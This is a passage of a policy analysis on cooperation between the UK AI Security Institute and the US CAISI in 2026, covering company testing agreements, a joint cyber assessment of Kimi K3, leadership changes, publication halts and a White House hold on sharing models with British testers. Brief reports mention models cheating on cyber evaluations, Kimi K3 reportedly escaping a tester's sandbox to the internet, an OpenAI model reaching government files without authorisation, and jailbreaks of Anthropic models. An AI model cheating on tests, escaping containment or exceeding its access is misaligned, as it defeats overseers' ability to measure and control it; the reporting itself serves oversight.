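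CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but NIST did not set out the new terms. NIST's 2024 announcement gave UK AISI a small role, while its 2026 announcement does not mention the institute. The agreements may still provide for British involvement, but outsiders cannot tell without the texts.

The Commerce Department soon removed its notice of the three new agreements from its website, Reuters found in a story republished by Republic World as *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Neither report suggests that CAISI or the companies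 cancelled the agreements.

In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft announced an agreement with each institute. Both involve testing its frontier models and safeguards, but the research differs. With CAISI and NIST, Microsoft will develop repeatable methods, including shared datasets and procedures, for provoking unexpected behaviour and finding ways to misuse a system. With UK AISI, it will study high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations. The division follows the institutes' remits after the renamings, with CAISI focused on methods and measurement and UK AISI on effects on society.

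ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI also agreed to give their models to both institutes. This is probably a mistake, because NIST announced agreements between those companies and CAISI only, and Microsoft wrote only about itself. Google DeepMind did have a separate research memorandum with the British, which the AI Security Institute announced on 11 December 2025, the same week that Washington suspended the technology deal. xAI seems to have no confirmed British agreement.

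### Why a government memorandum cannot guarantee access

AI companies are not parties to the 2024 memorandum or the Technology Prosperity Deal. Suppose xAI gives CAISI an unreleased model and CAISI wants British staff to test it too. In the memorandum, the two sides say they wish to share information, but only within the limits of "contracts", so CAISI would need xAI's consent unless its agreement with xAI already allowed sharing. UK AISI could also ask xAI directly for access, but the company could refuse.

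This arrangement protected the institutes' work in December 2025. Because the companies had agreed to cooperate with each institute separately, the US government could suspend a deal between governments without cutting off the UK's access to models. But it also left the UK vulnerable to pressure on the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite the White House's September 2026 request that developers temporarily withhold new models from the UK.

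Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give UK AISI a right to see models. A better memorandum could still have included an American promise not to discourage companies from working with the British institute. No such promise appears in the Technology Prosperity Deal or in the published summary of the 2024 memorandum.

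## January to August 2026: a joint assessment of Kimi K3 and changes of leadership at the US center

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results under both names. This was apparently their first joint report on a new model since the one on o1 in December 2024. They tested only the model's hacking skills. CAISI lost two directors between April and July, and in June the White House reportedly stopped it from publishing its evaluations.

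### The alarm over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of models' text answers, and cost 40% less. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, including CAISI's April estimate that DeepSeek's newest model lagged by about eight months.

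UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated that the best recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The two institutes had therefore tested the same Chinese model separately and published different figures for its lag. The figures need not conflict, since UK AISI measured only hacking, but policymakers who saw both would have had to work that out themselves.

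### Two tests of hacking skill

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks gives the model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and asks it to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches: reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, taking control of what the program does next, and finally running any code the attacker chooses.

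The second test, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had also used on GPT-5.5. The network has about 20 machines, and the model starts with a foothold inside it. Testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

The institutes compared Kimi K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the best at hacking among open-weight models in June. The table uses the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

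| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | None reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

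The institutes' main finding, that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best American models, is well supported. The test had only 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wide, but not wide enough to explain a gap of 44 percentage points. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on the same test is only eight points and would be doubtful on its own, but Kimi K3 also got further through the simulated network, which makes the lead more believable. The security company Irregular found the same order in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. On one set of challenges, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none, but Kimi K3 had no verified success on a harder set.

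Most headlines were about the gap between Kimi K3 and US models, such as *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts deserved as much attention. The institutes concluded from it that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. UK AISI had said much the same about GPT-5.5 in the spring, also after one success in ten attempts. This is weak evidence, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But it suggests that a model due to become free to download was close, on this test, to where a leading American model had been a few months before.

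### Limits of the assessment

The institutes called their results preliminary and said they had run only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. They showed 95% confidence intervals on their charts but did not give the numbers in the text.

Their chart of Chinese and American progress over time has the weakest support. It uses a method based on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and test-takers' ability together, so models can be placed on one scale without all taking the same tests. A 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points higher would succeed about 91% of the time. The other models' positions come from tasks in several areas of hacking, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone. If a model placed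 this way happened to be bad at exploiting browser flaws, the chart would understate its overall hacking ability.

Two other findings from UK AISI that summer bear on the scores. It had shown that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. Two days before the Kimi K3 assessment, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The assessment does not mention any check for cheating.

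The comparison of capabilities is also a poor guide to who could misuse which model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the public American models, even though it is weaker. In its study of open-weight models, UK AISI added that a developer who releases the weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

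The institutes also did not name the leading American models they compared with Kimi K3. UK AISI named every model in its own study that month, and the 2024 reports had named the models used for comparison. Neither institute gave a reason for the omission, though the developers' contracts or the new American restrictions on publishing might explain it. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell how many months Kimi K3 was behind.

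### Who ran which test?

The institutes attributed every result to "UK AISI / CAISI", so the division of work has to be inferred. "The Last Ones" is a British test, and UK AISI's earlier study had already found that GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11. All three charts are credited to CAISI and NIST, and the comparison of American and Chinese progress matches a task that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025. UK AISI most likely supplied the network simulation, and CAISI the trend analysis. Either institute could have run ExploitBench, which is public.

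The assessment was in one way more integrated than the 2024 tests, because the institutes presented a single set of findings without saying which of them produced each result. But they published far less, a web page about hacking only, instead of a long technical report on several subjects.

The timing also differed. The 2024 tests took place before release, but the institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it. This was too late to influence the release but four days before the planned publication of the model's weights.

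This kind of work suits both institutes' new remits, which cover foreign models and prioritize hacking. The US government could also easily publish a finding that American models were ahead, and the finding did not expose a weakness in any American company's product. In November 2025, CAISI had assessed an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, without the British institute. NIST's report on that model covered software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking, so involving the British institute did not widen the range of subjects.

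### Testing without the developer's consent

Open-weight models are the easiest for two governments to test together because the developer cannot refuse testers access, choose the timing or watch the tests. There is also no contract to stop one institute from showing the other its results, so the main obstacle to sharing in the 2024 memorandum does not apply.

Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the institutes tested it. Moonshot had promised to release them by 27 July, and the assessment came out on 23 July, so the testers must have used a hosted copy, possibly as ordinary customers. Whoever ran the servers could in principle have blocked them or recorded their activity. UK AISI had planned to run its usual hacking tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were out, but the institutes published the joint assessment before then. Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according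 to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### Two directors gone in three months

CAISI published the assessment without a permanent director. In April the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

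*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the department. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different direction while he was still joining. In both accounts, somebody above CAISI changed course within days. Only the Post's account gives a reason, which the department's account does not contradict.

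The replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI.

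The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that Raman was still filling in. It also mentioned departures from the center but gave no number, so it is unclear whether they compare with the losses across NIST in 2025. At least one senior scientist, Paul Christiano, was still there in July. He was CAISI's head of AI safety and had once led OpenAI's work on alignment.

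These changes of leadership make it harder to plan a joint test, because the partners need months to agree on methods and on what to publish. The Kimi K3 assessment came out three days after Fall's resignation became public, so the technical staff could evidently keep a short project going without him.

### The halt in publications

CAISI was still publishing at the start of May, when NIST posted CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Commerce Department announced the three new company agreements that it soon took off its website. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

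The reported instruction came around the time President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking capabilities of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

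Detailed findings may help attackers, which is an obvious reason for secrecy, and the NSA has expertise that CAISI lacks. But the order alone does not explain why an unclassified center should stop publishing the kind of work it had published safely before, including its findings on Chinese models.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this argument on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios of the White House science office. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) supports the NSA's role but asks the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible". Budd thought open findings helped other researchers, and noted that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

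Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why Burns and Fall had left, why the company agreements had been removed from the website and why reports had been blocked (Khanna, 2026). He cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, which went further than Axios's account of Fall's departure. He was particularly concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it had been instructed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan.

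Khanna cited the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that CAISI mattered. He also cited an August report that Kimi K3 had escaped from another tester's closed environment and reached the open internet. He asked how the department would deal with such risks while CAISI had no permanent director, requesting answers by 1 September.

The halt was not complete. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on NIST's website about six weeks after the Journal's report, and NIST updated the page on 12 August. Nobody has explained the exception. It may have helped that the assessment covered a Chinese model and that its main finding was favorable to American industry. It may also have helped that UK AISI could have published its share of the results anyway. If either explanation is right, the British partnership gave CAISI one of its few remaining ways to publish.

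UK AISI had no comparable interruption. It published more than 30 posts on its website between February and July 2026, including its own evaluations of the hacking skills of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of those skills.

### Money and staff

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because the center was also receiving half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September.

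Published comparisons of the two budgets differ mainly in whether they include the loan. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, and Transformer described British funding as almost six times larger. At the exchange rate the New York Times used in May, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
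|---|---|---|
| Annual funding in 2026 | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British number |
| Testing record | More than 30 advanced models by spring 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Head at the end of August 2026 | Henry de Zoete, director | Arvind Raman, acting director |

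The staff figures are approximate. Transformer wrote that UK AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI. If that refers to the British technical staff, CAISI had roughly 30 employees. Sources also differ on UK AISI's total. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express, gave it roughly 100 employees, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The lower number probably leaves out policy and support staff.

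CAISI did a surprising amount of testing for its size and small budget, although most of it never became public. Its total cannot be compared directly with UK AISI's, because NIST counted evaluations while DSIT counted the models tested, and one model can have several evaluations.

The funding gap was likely to grow. In October the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A bill before the House science committee would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and set out its role in law. Another draft proposed $100 million, more than UK AISI's budget before the October increase, but it had little chance of passing in that Congress.

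UK AISI also changed leaders. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a senior post at DSIT in 2025, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont would replace him. The institute then had an interim director for almost a year. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported the appointment of de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder who had helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, who had led its research teams, became chief strategy officer.

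These people knew the institute, and some had influence well beyond it. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025. In July 2026, according to Computer Weekly, a minister in Andy Burnham's government said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. CAISI had much less influence in the US government. Transformer found that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology a few days before the Trump administration put export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models, but to have had little effect on the decision.

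### An unequal partnership

In the 2024 memorandum, the two governments presented the institutes as equal partners. By 2026, UK AISI was doing most of the visible work on American models. Anthropic gave it access to Mythos in April, and it was the only government body outside the United States with access. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In 2024, a test of this importance would probably have led to a joint report.

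Transformer found the same imbalance in company documents. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since CAISI may share its findings privately or in classified form.

CAISI still contributes things that the UK could not easily buy. It can call on experts from the NSA and other American agencies, it is in the same country as the leading developers, and it has followed Chinese models since 2025. It would be sensible for UK AISI to build large simulations and spend months attacking safeguards, while CAISI worked on measurement methods and comparisons with China. The Kimi K3 assessment looks like a small example of this division of labour.

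Joint results are difficult to publish because both sides must approve a joint report, while UK AISI can publish its own results when it likes, subject to its agreements with companies. If the US government does not want CAISI to publish on American models, UK AISI has to publish alone or keep joint findings private. More British money would pay for more tests but would not remove the need for American approval, and the US government would increasingly depend on a foreign institute for public evidence about models built in its own country.

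## September to December 2026: Washington asks developers to withhold models from British testers, then relents

UK AISI can publish evidence about American models only while American companies let it test them, and that access came into doubt in September 2026. Anthropic kept a new model from the institute, and Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request, and a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models. American officials have said almost nothing about this on the record, so the dates of the hold and the models it affected are less certain than the headlines suggested.

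### The block on foreign users in June

In June, the US government had already used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials acted after finding a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story, and the ban applied even to foreigners working for American AI companies. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide for several weeks. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against America's partners.

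One peer told the House of Lords on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. The minister who answered said the models were unavailable everywhere, including in the United States. The minister did not give a reason, but Anthropic may have withdrawn the models from everybody because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones.

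The block came too late to affect British testing before release. The minister said UK AISI had tested both models before Anthropic launched them, and that only a handful of organisations had such access. Another peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could have produced instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. This peer wanted UK AISI to have legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the findings, and said existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their own sectors.

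Still, developers had now seen the administration use the law to shut out foreign users within hours. In August the Financial Times reported that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

### Claude Mythos 5.1, for American organisations only

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, describing it as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity, the two main subjects of the 2024 joint tests. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the model has relaxed safeguards and that Anthropic gave it only to approved members of Project Glasswing, a programme it set up after launching the first Mythos model. All of these first users were American.

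On 9 September the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not tested Anthropic's model before its release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model for testing. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a pattern in which UK AISI would no longer see the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but they had no confirmation.

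Anthropic's launch announcement gives some support to the suspicion. The company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to offer the model to more domestic and international partners. The US government therefore already had some say in who received Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was also keeping it from most American organisations. Anthropic had its own reason to avoid another fight with the administration, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks.

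The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Parliament. He was probably replying to a letter of 7 September from Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne's letter did not mention Anthropic. He wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, and complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. He asked for a reply by 15 September.

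De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. MPs learned from this that Anthropic had not singled out the institute, but not why it had limited the model to organisations in the United States. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He also wrote that trusted relationships let the institute test "a range of models", a careful phrase that would be true even if the institute could not test the most important one.

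### The request from the National Cyber Director's office

Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a full account of Politico's story.

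The next day a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. However, the official was also unnamed and may have known only second-hand what the White House had told two American companies. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet.

Unlike the June ban, the request Politico described had no legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably have refused it, just as they could have refused to let UK AISI test their models at all. But they would have had good reason to agree after seeing the administration withdraw Anthropic's models from foreign users in an afternoon.

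British officials played down the request. They told Bloomberg that the two countries were working closely on the issue, and the government said in a statement that UK AISI was still working with both companies. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York proposing Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and the institute as a leader in AI safety. He had met Trump there two days before Politico's story. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

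### "Every new frontier model"

The American official told Politico that reviewing models first in the US "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". GPT-6 Astra is the best test of this claim. On 9 September a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had tested Astra the previous week, before its public release, and de Zoete told MPs the same. OpenAI therefore gave the institute its most powerful model around the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1.

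The official cannot have meant that British testers always had to wait until a model was public, but may have meant only that American testers went first, which would still allow a British test before release. For example, OpenAI could have sent Astra to the US government in August and to UK AISI a week or two later. Neither OpenAI nor the two governments seem to have published the order of the tests, so the Astra tests neither support nor contradict this narrower claim.

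Anthropic's earlier models make even the narrower claim doubtful. UK AISI had access to Mythos in April, and in June it tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. If American officials had finished reviewing those two models before the British received them, the Americans should have had a chance to find the jailbreak before the launch, instead of stopping foreign access afterwards. They may have missed it, but Transformer reported that CAISI was testing Anthropic's technology only days before the export controls, which also suggests that the US had no settled review that every model had to pass.

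More likely, the White House adopted the policy during the summer, after the June jailbreak, and did not apply it evenly. The official may also have described a general wish to see new models early as though it were an established rule. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google and other American companies also develop frontier models.

### Who should test first?

The argument for letting the US test models first is strongest for hacking. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American government systems, so the people who run those systems need time to fix the flaws before others get the model. Giving more organisations early access also raises the risk of theft or a leak, especially since testers often need versions with the safeguards switched off. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* suggests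 that Washington may also have worried about foreign governments having powerful models that American authorities had not yet assessed.

These dangers were plausible. In the week of Politico's report, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

On the other hand, UK AISI looks for weaknesses that could harm Americans too. OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their safeguards because of its findings, and it had several times the funding of its American counterpart. Delaying its work would leave American companies without some of their best outside testing when they could most easily fix any problems it found.

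Even a short American head start could take up most of the time available for testing before a model's release. UK AISI would then have to rush its test or wait until the model is public, even if nobody in Washington intended to exclude it. The official cited by Politico gave no time limit for the US review.

Britain also wants early access for its own protection. UK AISI's findings on Mythos had helped the government and the National Cyber Security Centre advise British companies before attackers could use similar models. According to Minval Politika, British officials were also concerned about economic damage if the country fell behind in access to the newest models. These are national interests, much like the American wish to secure American systems first, and they don't depend on UK AISI finding flaws for American companies to repair.

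A head start of a few days for American defenders seems reasonable when a model is unusually good at hacking. An open-ended hold is much harder to justify, because any flaw that UK AISI would have caught stays in the model for longer. The governments could also let both institutes test at once, with UK AISI agreeing to report any weakness in American systems to Washington first. That would protect those systems and keep the second test, but the two governments would have to write down who receives what and when.

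### No visible role for CAISI or the 2024 memorandum

Press accounts of the request do not mention CAISI, and the official who spoke to Politico did not say who would carry out the American reviews. CAISI was the obvious choice because it had agreements with both companies and had tested their models for two years, but Trump's June order had given the National Security Agency a large role in classified assessments of models' hacking skills.

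The centre does not appear in the story, which is weak evidence that it was not involved. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. If both reports are right, Cairncross or his office acted twice within about four months to limit what outsiders could learn about American models, first from CAISI's publications and then from UK AISI's tests.

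Neither government seems to have mentioned the 2024 memorandum either. Its published terms would have given Britain little ground for complaint, because they do not restrict what either government may ask of a company. According to the British website notice of 2024, however, the institutes had agreed to "share model access". If the signed text contains such a promise, the White House's request went against its spirit, and British ministers could have said so. They may have avoided a public quarrel because they were trying to change the US government's mind.

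### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access to models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose summary of the report appeared in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC called the American measure a "ban", which sounds more formal than anything Politico had described.

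Narayan said in London the next day that Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that the institute had lost access. Reuters pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked.

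He was more specific about the testing itself, saying the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. His example therefore shows that UK AISI had access to a new American frontier model in October, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing theirs.

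The table gives the best public evidence for each part of the episode.

| Claim | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete's letter to MPs |
| A White House office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for US review | One unnamed American official and one unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Suspicion among British officials; Politico's view that Anthropic appeared to have complied |
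| OpenAI withheld a model because of the request | None apparent |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report, with partial support from Narayan |
| UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan, on the record |
| UK AISI later received Mythos 5.1 | None apparent |

Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Other coverage identifies only Mythos 5.1 as withheld, so Kelly may have counted the same refusal twice or assumed that the request also covered Anthropic's latest release.

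Politico reported the hold 17 days before the Telegraph reported its end, but the hold may have lasted longer. If Anthropic left UK AISI out on 1 September because of the White House, the hold had lasted at least 40 days by the time of the Telegraph story. It may not have stopped any tests of OpenAI's models, since the institute had finished testing Astra before Politico's story and OpenAI may not have had another model ready to share.

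The reversal left the institute's access no more secure than before. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the access would last, he answered that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He based his confidence on "the conversations we've had", and neither government seems to have published any written terms. The White House could repeat its request when the next model with strong hacking skills arrives.

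### CAISI becomes CAISSI

The American centre's name changed again during the hold. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Under the order, federal departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and in documents whose wording the law does not set, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

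CAISI needed a new name because its old one contained "AI". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and news agencies were using the new name by 12 October.

The switch to "Super Intelligence" did not widen what the centre tests. Trump's order gives the term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The order also asks officials to work on a possible new definition within 60 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick published a list of new functions along with the name CAISI in June 2025, but no similar list seems to have come with CAISSI.

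The names on NIST's website can be newer than the dates beside them, as on its page about agent hijacking. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* dates from 2017, long before the federal government used the term, but NIST modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump's order.

### Who directs American testing?

By the autumn the White House had more influence over the centre than its place in the Commerce Department suggested. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the science and technology office (Reuters summary in CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

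That would date the invitation to around April, when the White House reportedly removed the centre's new director after four days. It would also mean that Cairncross was helping to run CAISI when his office asked companies to withhold models from the centre's British partner. However, the account relies entirely on unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department.

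The arrangement seems to have been informal. No published order moved the centre out of NIST, whose director was still filling in as the centre's head in November. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. The move may give the three officials more influence, but it may also leave the centre's remaining staff less sure whose approval they need.

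On 4 October, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

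The force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advances in AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, which CAISSI also covers, and how companies report breaches. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. According to TechRadar, the White House could extend the force's work or transfer it elsewhere, so CAISSI's role may stay unsettled until at least early 2027.

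UK AISI's practical problem is knowing whom to deal with. In 2024 it could plan a joint test with US AISI's staff and expect the Commerce Department to approve the result. By October 2026, it might need CAISSI, Cairncross, Kratsios and possibly Clayton's group to agree before the Americans could publish with it. The move could also help the partnership if the three officials know the British team and can explain the value of its work to the people who asked for the hold.

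UK AISI was also moving closer to the prime minister, as a minister had said in July it would. Byrne addressed a copy of his September letter to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and a business and science department, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered ITPro's questions about Mythos 5.1.

### Britain looks beyond Washington

On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it, citing a four-page letter dated the day before from the AI Security Institute (2026). The institute warned that companies increasingly used AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham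 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Loss of control was thus still a major concern for the British institute, but it gets little attention in CAISSI's published functions. If UK AISI now gives self-improving AI priority over hacking and weapons, the two institutes may have less reason to test together, unless the Super Intelligence Force also takes up self-improving AI.

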